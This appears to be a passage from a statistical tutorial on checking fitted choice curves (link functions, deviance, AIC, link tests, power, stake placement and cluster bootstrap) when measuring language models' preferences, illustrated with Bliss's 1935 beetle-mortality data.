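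So what determines the crossing? According to the paper, almost entirely the heights of the two plateaus. Let $H$ be the share of "yes" answers for helpful actions and $A$ the share for harmful ones, and let $z = \Phi^{-1}$ be the probit transformation. The fitted crossing is then very nearly

$$\tau \approx -0.09 - 1.61\,\frac{z(H)+z(A)}{z(H)-z(A)}$$

With the median shares, 0.47 and 0.15, the crossing is at 1.8, although the step is between −1 and 0. If the upper plateau rose to 0.60, the crossing would move to 0.9 even if the step stayed in place. Because the crossing depends on the height of the plateau, it is not an exchange rate, and the researchers use only its sign and its rank among models.

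A low plateau may come from a preference for one answer word. To test this, the researchers also asked 16 models reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. A preference for "no" raises the crossing in the original version and lowers it in the reversed one, just as an order bonus moves the two crossings of the confidence dilemma apart. The threshold without the preference is halfway between the original and reversed crossings.

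Four models, three from the Qwen3.5 family and GLM-4-32B, mostly answered "no" to both versions of the question. As a result, 15 to 20 percent of their answers counted as decisions to act with the original wording and about 75 to 90 percent with the reversed wording, so averaging the two would have given a share near one half. Once the preference for "no" was removed, their thresholds were within one unit of zero. The other twelve models remained reluctant to act even after this correction.

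## How can one check whether the fitted curve is good enough?

Software returns an indifference point whatever the choice shares look like, so researchers have to compare the fitted curve with the shares. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), which fits utility functions to models' choices between gambles, points out that many earlier studies interpreted such functions without first checking closely how well they fitted the choices.

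The classic data for comparing link functions come from an experiment on flour beetles, whose results the biologist Chester Bliss published in 1935. Eight groups of beetles spent five hours in carbon disulphide gas, each at a different concentration. The dose corresponds to the stake, and the share of beetles killed corresponds to the choice share. The table compares two fits on a logarithmic dose axis, using the fitted probabilities in Massey University's *Practical Computing Exercise for Week 6*.

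| Dose (mg/L) | Killed / exposed | Logistic: predicted deaths | Residual | Compl. log-log: predicted deaths | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49.1 | 6 / 59 | 3.5 | +1.28 | 5.6 | +0.18 |
| 53.0 | 13 / 60 | 9.8 | +1.06 | 11.3 | +0.56 |
| 56.9 | 18 / 62 | 22.5 | −1.20 | 21.0 | −0.80 |
| 60.8 | 28 / 56 | 33.9 | −1.59 | 30.4 | −0.63 |
| 64.8 | 52 / 63 | 50.1 | +0.61 | 47.8 | +1.29 |
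| 68.7 | 53 / 59 | 53.3 | −0.13 | 54.1 | −0.52 |
| 72.6 | 61 / 62 | 59.2 | +1.25 | 61.1 | −0.12 |
| 76.5 | 60 / 60 | 58.7 | +1.59 | 59.9 | +0.32 |

### Plot the shares first

The simplest check is to plot every choice share with a 95 percent interval and draw the fitted curve on the same plot. The textbook interval, the share plus or minus two standard errors, has zero width when a model gives the same answer all 50 times. The Wilson interval avoids this, and for 0 out of 50 it runs from 0 to 7 percent.

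A plot quickly shows plateaus, reversals at round numbers and coding mistakes, but small errors that form a pattern are hard to see in it. For example, the logistic curve is probably the wrong one for the beetle data, even though it passes through all eight Wilson intervals.

### Deviance

The deviance adds up the misfit over all stakes. With $n_j$ answers at stake $j$, of which $Y_j$ chose option A, and a fitted probability $p_j$, it is

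$$D = 2\sum_j \left[ Y_j \ln\frac{Y_j}{n_j p_j} + (n_j - Y_j)\ln\frac{n_j-Y_j}{n_j(1-p_j)} \right]$$

A term with a count of zero contributes nothing. At 60.8 mg/L, 28 of 56 beetles died and the logistic curve predicts 33.9 deaths, so this dose contributes $2[28\ln(28/33.9) + 28\ln(28/22.1)] = 2.54$. The residual in the table is the negative square root of that contribution, because fewer beetles died than the curve predicts.

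If the curve is right and every stake has plenty of answers, $D$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of stakes minus the number of fitted coefficients, here $8-2=6$. Murray and Munz report deviances of 11.23 for the logistic link, 10.12 for the probit and 3.45 for the complementary log-log in *Binomial Link Functions*. Sampling noise alone would produce values at least this large in 8, 12 and 75 percent of experiments, respectively. All three deviances are below the usual 5 percent cutoff of 12.6, so all three curves are acceptable by this test.

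The logistic fit to the confidence dilemma also passes. Its deviance is 4.0 with 4 degrees of freedom, and noise alone would produce a larger deviance 40 percent of the time.

Answers need to be grouped by stake before this calculation, because the deviance for single yes-or-no outcomes does not follow a chi-square distribution. Entering the 481 beetles one by one gives the same logistic curve but a deviance of 372 with 479 degrees of freedom, which would look like an excellent fit if judged against that distribution.

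### A simulated reference distribution

The chi-square approximation can also fail for grouped answers. It is safer to simulate how large the deviance would be if the fitted curve were true:

1. Draw a random count at every stake from the fitted curve, with the same number of answers as in the experiment.
2. Refit the curve to these counts and calculate the deviance.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and find the fraction of simulated deviances at least as large as the real one.

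Wichmann and Hill recommend 10,000 repetitions but leave out the refitting in step 2. This makes the test too lenient, because only the real data are then compared with a curve fitted to them. For the beetle data, it amounts to comparing the deviance of 11.2 with a chi-square distribution with 8 degrees of freedom instead of 6, which raises the p-value from 8 to 19 percent.

Their simulations show that the chi-square approximation can be badly wrong in either direction. With six levels, 50 trials at each, and most of the true probabilities close to 1, the chi-square test failed to reject 60 percent of the data sets that a test using the simulated distribution rejected. With 240 levels and two trials at each, it rejected 90 percent of data sets that came from the correct curve. They found that serious errors were normal with fewer than about 20 trials per level. Both errors are plausible here,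 because a language model that switches sharply produces many shares near 0 and 1, and *Cash or Comfort?* collected only five answers at each reward.

Simulated data sets sometimes have no best-fitting curve, because their shares separate perfectly or fall as the stake rises. Discarding these data sets would distort the reference distribution. Palamedes Toolbox's *How a Maximum-Likelihood fit may fail* describes how to keep them by using the likelihood of the step or flat line that the curve approaches but never reaches.

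### Patterns in the residuals

Deviance does not depend on the order of the residuals. If a curve is right, the signs of its residuals should be random along the stakes. For the confidence dilemma, they alternate from one stake to the next. For the beetles, the logistic residuals are positive at the two lowest doses, negative at the next two, and strongly positive at the two highest, so the curve predicts too few deaths at both ends and too many in the lower middle.

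Wichmann and Hill turn this inspection into a test by calculating the correlation between the residuals and the fitted probabilities, then comparing it with correlations from simulated data. In one of their vision experiments, the deviance was unremarkable, at the 48th percentile of the simulated values. But the correlation was −0.61, and only 0.15 percent of simulations had one that low, so they rejected the curve.

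This test detects only patterns that rise or fall steadily. The correlation for the beetles' logistic fit is just 0.08, because the effects of the positive residuals at the two ends cancel out.

Wichmann and Hill also plot residuals in the order of data collection, to check whether an observer improved with practice. A language model doesn't learn between separate conversations, but a company may update the model during an experiment. If the researcher asked about the lowest stakes on Monday and the highest on Friday, an update between those days would look like an effect of the stake. Randomizing the order of the questions prevents this, and the plot can then reveal the update.

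### Comparing links and axes

To choose among several curves, researchers often use the Akaike information criterion (AIC) or the Bayesian one (BIC):

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L, \qquad \text{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln L$$

$L$ is the likelihood of the fitted curve, $k$ is the number of coefficients and $n$ is the sample size. A lower criterion value is better. Every curve in the next table has two coefficients, so AIC and deviance rank them in the same order.

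| Link and dose axis | Deviance | AIC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic, logarithmic | 11.2 | 41.4 |
| Probit, logarithmic | 10.1 | 40.3 |
| Logistic, linear | 7.6 | 37.8 |
| Complementary log-log, linear | 3.7 | 33.9 |
| Complementary log-log, logarithmic | 3.4 | 33.6 |

If the AICs of two such curves differ by $\Delta$, the data are $e^{\Delta/2}$ times as probable under the one with the lower AIC. For the logistic and the complementary log-log on the logarithmic axis, this factor is 49, so one fits clearly better than the other even though both passed the deviance test.

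The table also shows why links and axes should be compared together. Most textbook treatments of the beetle data vary only the link, but R Documentation's *Beetle* follows the statisticians Burnham and Anderson in comparing dose, log dose and their squares as predictors. Putting the logistic curve on a linear axis almost halves the difference in deviance between it and the complementary log-log. The axis makes almost no difference to the complementary log-log, because the highest dose is only 1.56 times the lowest.

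BIC and AIC can rank the candidates differently when they have different numbers of coefficients, for example when one of them includes a lapse rate. Marks and Vollberg used BIC to choose among six value functions for each simulated participant, ranging from a straight line to a curve with separate scales and exponents for gains and losses. When answers are grouped, the analyst has to decide what to count as $n$. Each extra coefficient adds 6.2 points to the BIC penalty if $n$ is the 481 beetles, but only 2.1 if it is the eight doses.

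Both criteria only rank the candidates, so the top-ranked curve may still fit badly. Including a curve that is not S-shaped helps, such as the step function that did nearly as well as the logistic in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*. All candidates must also be compared on the same answers, so if one uses a logarithmic stakes axis, which cannot show zero, answers at a stake of zero have to be left out for all of them.

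As in the dinner example, the candidates nearly agree on the halfway point but not on the tails:

| Estimated dose (mg/L) killing | 0.1% | 50% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic, logarithmic | 37.2 | 59.1 | 80.5 |
| Probit, logarithmic | 41.1 | 59.0 | 77.4 |
| Logistic, linear | 31.7 | 59.4 | 77.9 |
| Complementary log-log, linear | 18.3 | 60.4 | 72.6 |
| Complementary log-log, logarithmic | 30.3 | 60.1 | 73.2 |

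The estimates of the 50 percent dose are within 3 percent of each other. The two complementary log-log fits have nearly the same AIC, but the estimated dose that kills 1 beetle in 1,000 is 30 mg/L under one and 18 mg/L under the other. The lowest dose Bliss tested was 49 mg/L, so no check on these eight groups can settle which estimate is better.

### Link tests

*Goodness of Link Tests for Generalized Linear Models* (Pregibon, 1980) proposed testing a link by expanding the model around it. In the most common version, the researcher fits the curve, calculates $\eta = b_0 + b_1x$ at each stake, and refits with $\eta^2$ as an additional predictor. If the link and axis are right, the squared term should barely improve the fit.

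Adding the link test's extra coefficient to the logistic fit on log dose lowers the deviance from 11.2 to 3.2. Noise would produce a drop this large in only about 1 in 200 experiments. The link test is more sensitive than the overall deviance because it checks for one kind of misfit, a bend. The complementary log-log curve is certain to pass, because the extra coefficient would have to lower the deviance by 3.84 for the curve to fail, and its total deviance is only 3.4.

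The test's name is a little misleading for graded dilemmas. When the stake is the only predictor, adding $\eta^2$ is the same as adding $x^2$, so a significant result means that the link or the axis is wrong but doesn't show which.

Another way to test a link is to fit a family that contains it. The statistician Aranda-Ordaz proposed this asymmetric family in 1981:

$$P = 1-(1+\lambda e^{\eta})^{-1/\lambda}$$

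The asymmetric Aranda-Ordaz family gives the logistic curve at $\lambda = 1$ and approaches the complementary log-log as $\lambda$ approaches 0. (A second, symmetric family gives the logistic at 0, nearly the probit at 0.4 and a straight line at 1.) Li (2014), in *Choosing the Proper Link Function for Binary Data*, reproduces the asymmetric family's log-likelihoods for the beetle data, which rise from −186.24 at $\lambda = 1$ to −184.20 at 0.6 and −182.64 at 0.2. Li gives −182.70 at 0 and concludes that 0.2 is the best value. The −182.70 must be an error, because the deviances imply −182.34, so the fit keeps improving until $\lambda$ reaches 0, the complementary log-log. A 95 percent interval for $\lambda$ includes values up to about 0.6 and excludes the logistic.

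*Generalized Beetles* reaches a similar conclusion with a different family of curves, which raises the logistic curve to a power $\nu$. The estimate of $\nu$ is 0.34, with a 95 percent interval from 0.16 to 0.68. This interval excludes 1, the value that gives the ordinary logistic curve.

Stukel's family, whose tails can be adjusted separately, leads to a test that needs only ordinary logistic regression software. *Another Goodness-of-Fit Test for Logistic Regression* (Allison, 2014) explains how to run it. Instead of one squared term, the researcher adds two. The first equals $\eta^2$ where $\eta$ is positive and zero elsewhere, and the second equals $\eta^2$ where $\eta$ is negative and zero elsewhere. A joint test of both coefficients can then detect a misfit confined to one tail. Allison cites simulations in which this test was considerably better than two common alternatives at detecting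 a wrong link.

For grouped data, Allison recommends the deviance or Pearson's chi-square instead. But adding the two terms lowers the deviance by the same amount whether or not the answers are grouped, and Wichmann and Hill note that such *differences* in deviance follow the chi-square distribution well even where the deviance itself does not. With a graded dilemma, the main limitation is the number of stakes, because fitting four coefficients to six stakes leaves only two degrees of freedom.

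### Predicting stakes left out of the fit

A more demanding check is to leave out all the answers at some stakes levels, refit the curve, and predict the share of answers favoring each option at those levels. Leaving out a random tenth of the answers is not enough, because the remaining answers at the same levels still determine the shares.

The outermost stakes make the hardest test. This table shows predictions for the beetles' two lowest doses from curves fitted to the other six, on the logarithmic axis:

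| Dose (mg/L) | Deaths observed | Logistic prediction | Complementary log-log prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49.1 | 6 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| 53.0 | 13 | 4.9 | 10.0 |

The logistic curve predicts six deaths, but 19 beetles died. Uncertainty in the coefficients doesn't explain the gap, since the upper ends of the curve's 95 percent bands are only about three and nine deaths. This check is worth running before any extrapolation because it tests extrapolation on a small scale. Even if a curve predicts well one step beyond the data, that is weak evidence that it will predict well ten steps beyond.

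If the indifference point jumps when one stake is left out, the result depends too much on that stake. Wichmann and Hill also treat a stake as a probable outlier if leaving it out lowers the deviance by more than 6.63, the 1 percent cutoff for one extra coefficient. In the dinner example where the assistant interrupted only 20 times out of 100 at $32, leaving out that stake would lower the deviance by far more than this. Wichmann and Hill advise collecting more data around such a point before considering removing it.

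### Why R-squared and accuracy prove little

R-squared, the share of the variation that the curve explains, is high for almost any rising curve fitted to rising data. For the beetle data, it is 0.976 with the logistic link and 0.990 with the complementary log-log link. It is still 0.90 for the linear fit to the seven dinner stakes, even though that fit has a deviance of 63 and gives a price 66 percent too high.

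Accuracy is even less informative, since curves with different links often predict the same majority answers, as they did for the confidence dilemma. Li compared how well the three links predicted whether a beetle would die, and all three were correct 82.74 percent of the time. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well predictions rank the cases, was also the same for all three, at 0.901. The areas had to be equal because every rising curve puts the doses in the same order.

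*EconEvals* (2025) estimates the interest rate implied by a model's choices and reports a reliability score based on the distance between those choices and the best-fitting step function. The score is a good measure of how consistently a model applies one rate, but it can't replace a check of the fitted curve, because a model whose answers perfectly follow a gentle logistic curve would get a low score.

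### How many answers does a check need?

Passing a test means little if the test had no chance of rejecting the curve. The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects a curve that is wrong. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one set of dollar values can reproduce a model's answers. It adds that even if the values correctly passed, this would show only consistency, not that they accurately represent what a person wants.

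The dinner example illustrates how much power depends on the type of error. Suppose the seven choice shares in that example, at stakes from $1 to $64, are the true ones, so that a logistic curve on a logarithmic axis is correct. The table shows how many answers the deviance test needs to reject three wrong curves with 80 percent power:

| Wrong curve | Excess deviance with 100 answers per stake | Answers needed per stake |
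| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic, linear axis | 63 | 20 |
| Complementary log-log, logarithmic axis | 8.9 | 145 |
| Probit, logarithmic axis | 0.5 | 2,700 |

If the stakes tested span a wide enough range, an afternoon's work can show which stakes scale fits better. Telling a logistic link from a probit link would take almost 19,000 answers. Choosing the link with the lower deviance takes fewer, but with 100 answers at each stake, this method would pick the right link only about 64 percent of the time.

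Statisticians have long known that it takes a lot of data to tell a logit curve from a probit curve. *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models* (Giles, 2016) reviews the evidence. Chambers and Cox designed tests specifically for this pair in 1967 and found that they needed relatively large samples. In 2010, Chen and Tsurumi compared five selection criteria and found that at least 1,000 observations were necessary, and that none of the criteria was very effective when the two answers were about equally common. Murray and Munz generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 answers each from a probit curve. The probit had a lower deviance than the logit in 69.5 percent of them, compared with the 50 percent expected from choosing at random.

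Wiens and Li calculate that their test of logistic against probit has a power of up to 48 percent with only 33 observations. They give both curves the same fixed intercept and slope, which makes the probit much steeper, so the test mostly detects the difference in steepness. Researchers who estimate the slope for each link would lose nearly all of that power.

### Where to put the stakes

The best stakes for estimating a curve can be useless for checking whether it fits. If a researcher knows that the curve is logistic, the most efficient way to estimate its two coefficients is to ask half of the questions at the stake where the choice share is about 18 percent and half at the stake where it is about 82 percent. For the confidence dilemma, those stakes are $256 and $1,322.

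A curve with two coefficients fits data from only two stakes perfectly, whatever the link function or stakes scale. The deviance is zero, and there are no residuals to inspect. The logistic curve through these two shares crosses one half at $582 on a logarithmic scale and at $789 on a linear one, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

Adaptive procedures, which choose each new stake from the answers so far, have a milder form of the same problem. Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann (2005), in *Approximate Bayesian Inference for Psychometric Functions using MCMC Sampling*, advise against using such data to estimate a whole curve if the procedure was designed to find a single threshold. Such a procedure puts too few trials away from the threshold. Wiens and Li show the extreme case. With 31 of 33 observations at the halfway point, their test has a power of 6.6 percent, while a test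 that ignored the data would reject 5 percent of the time.

The stakes used to check the fit should therefore range widely enough to reach well into both tails of the curve. On a base-10 logarithmic axis, a logistic curve with slope $b_1$ takes $5.9/b_1$ powers of ten to rise from 5 to 95 percent. The confidence dilemma's curve, with a slope of 4.33, makes that rise between about $120 and $2,800.

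Nine stakes from about $90 to $3,800, each 1.6 times the one before, would cover this range with one extra stake at each end. They would leave seven degrees of freedom, enough to test for a bend and a lapse rate. The ratio of 1.6 also keeps most of the stakes away from round numbers. A pilot with a few answers at $1, $10, $100 and so on is usually enough to find the right region, though the researcher should shift those amounts slightly to avoid round numbers there too.

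### Repeated answers to one prompt

All these tests assume that the answers at one stake are independent draws with the same probability. This is almost exactly true when a researcher sends the same prompt in fresh conversations. But 100 such answers only show how the model responds to that prompt, so they don't count as 100 separate pieces of evidence about how it weighs a value.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured the consequences in a different task. Seven open-weight models judged whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per item. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two judgments of the same item, then $N$ repeats carry as much information as

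$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent judgments. On the balanced half of their benchmark, $\rho$ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. More repeats hardly help, because $N_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) finds much the same for programming tests. With a median correlation of 0.74, even unlimited reruns would reduce the variance of a model's score by a factor of only 1.34.

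The formula applies here, but these correlation values don't, because they come from different questions rather than different wordings of one dilemma. If $\rho$ between answers to the same wording were 0.5, then 500 answers to one wording would give about as much information as two independent answers, and 100 answers to each of five wordings would give about as much as ten.

*Overdispersion* means that choice shares vary more than independent sampling would produce. It appears if the wording changes from one stake to the next, since each share then also reflects the effect of its own wording. A common remedy is to divide the deviance by its degrees of freedom and multiply all variances by the result. A deviance of 20 with 5 degrees of freedom would multiply the variances by 4 and so double the width of every interval. This is reasonable only if the residuals have no pattern. If they do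 have one, the curve itself is wrong, and widening the intervals makes it look merely imprecise.

Pooling wordings can also make the deviance of the fit too small, so that a bad curve can pass. Suppose one wording has a share of 10 percent at some stake and another has 90 percent, and the researcher asks each 50 times. The pooled share is close to 50 percent, but its variance is only 36 percent of what 100 independent draws at 50 percent would have. Wichmann and Hill prove the general result for an observer who switches between two strategies in fixed proportions. This is another reason to fit each wording separately.

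### Resampling by wording

An interval meant to hold across wordings has to come from variation between wordings. The usual method is a *cluster bootstrap*. The researcher writes, say, 20 versions of the dilemma and runs the full ladder with each. The software then draws 20 versions at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each, calculates the indifference point and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) resamples whole prompts in this way and scores every model on the same draw, which keeps comparisons between models fair.

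Treating responses to the same item as independent can change a p-value substantially. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) fits a logistic model to 84 responses for each of 20 items. One effect has a p-value of 0.025 if all responses count as independent, and 0.18 if whole items are resampled. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result, arguing that a few resamples with almost no variation in the answers made the standard errors unstable, and that the effect had the same sign in 99.5 percent of resamples. This instability is a weakness of resampling with only 20 items, but it does not make the responses independent, so the p-value of 0.025 is not well supported, although the sign of the effect is.

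The confidence dilemma shows what is at stake. Its interval of $490 to $690 allows only for random sampling with one wording. Suppose, as before, that other wordings typically move the price by a factor of two. For a price that is meant to hold across wordings, the intervals are roughly these:

| Data | Total answers | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One wording | 300 | $150 to $2,300 |
| The same wording, asked 20 times as often | 6,000 | $150 to $2,300 |
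| 20 wordings | 6,000 | $430 to $790 |

Estimating the factor of two requires several wordings. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), which studies models that grade text, finds that even three wordings give a rough idea of how much the scores depend on wording.

The prompt wordings must differ enough to count as separate evidence. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) notes that near-duplicate prompts add little information beyond the first. But the wordings must still measure the same thing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on separating these sources of variation, treats a paraphrase that changes what is measured as a different measurement instrument.
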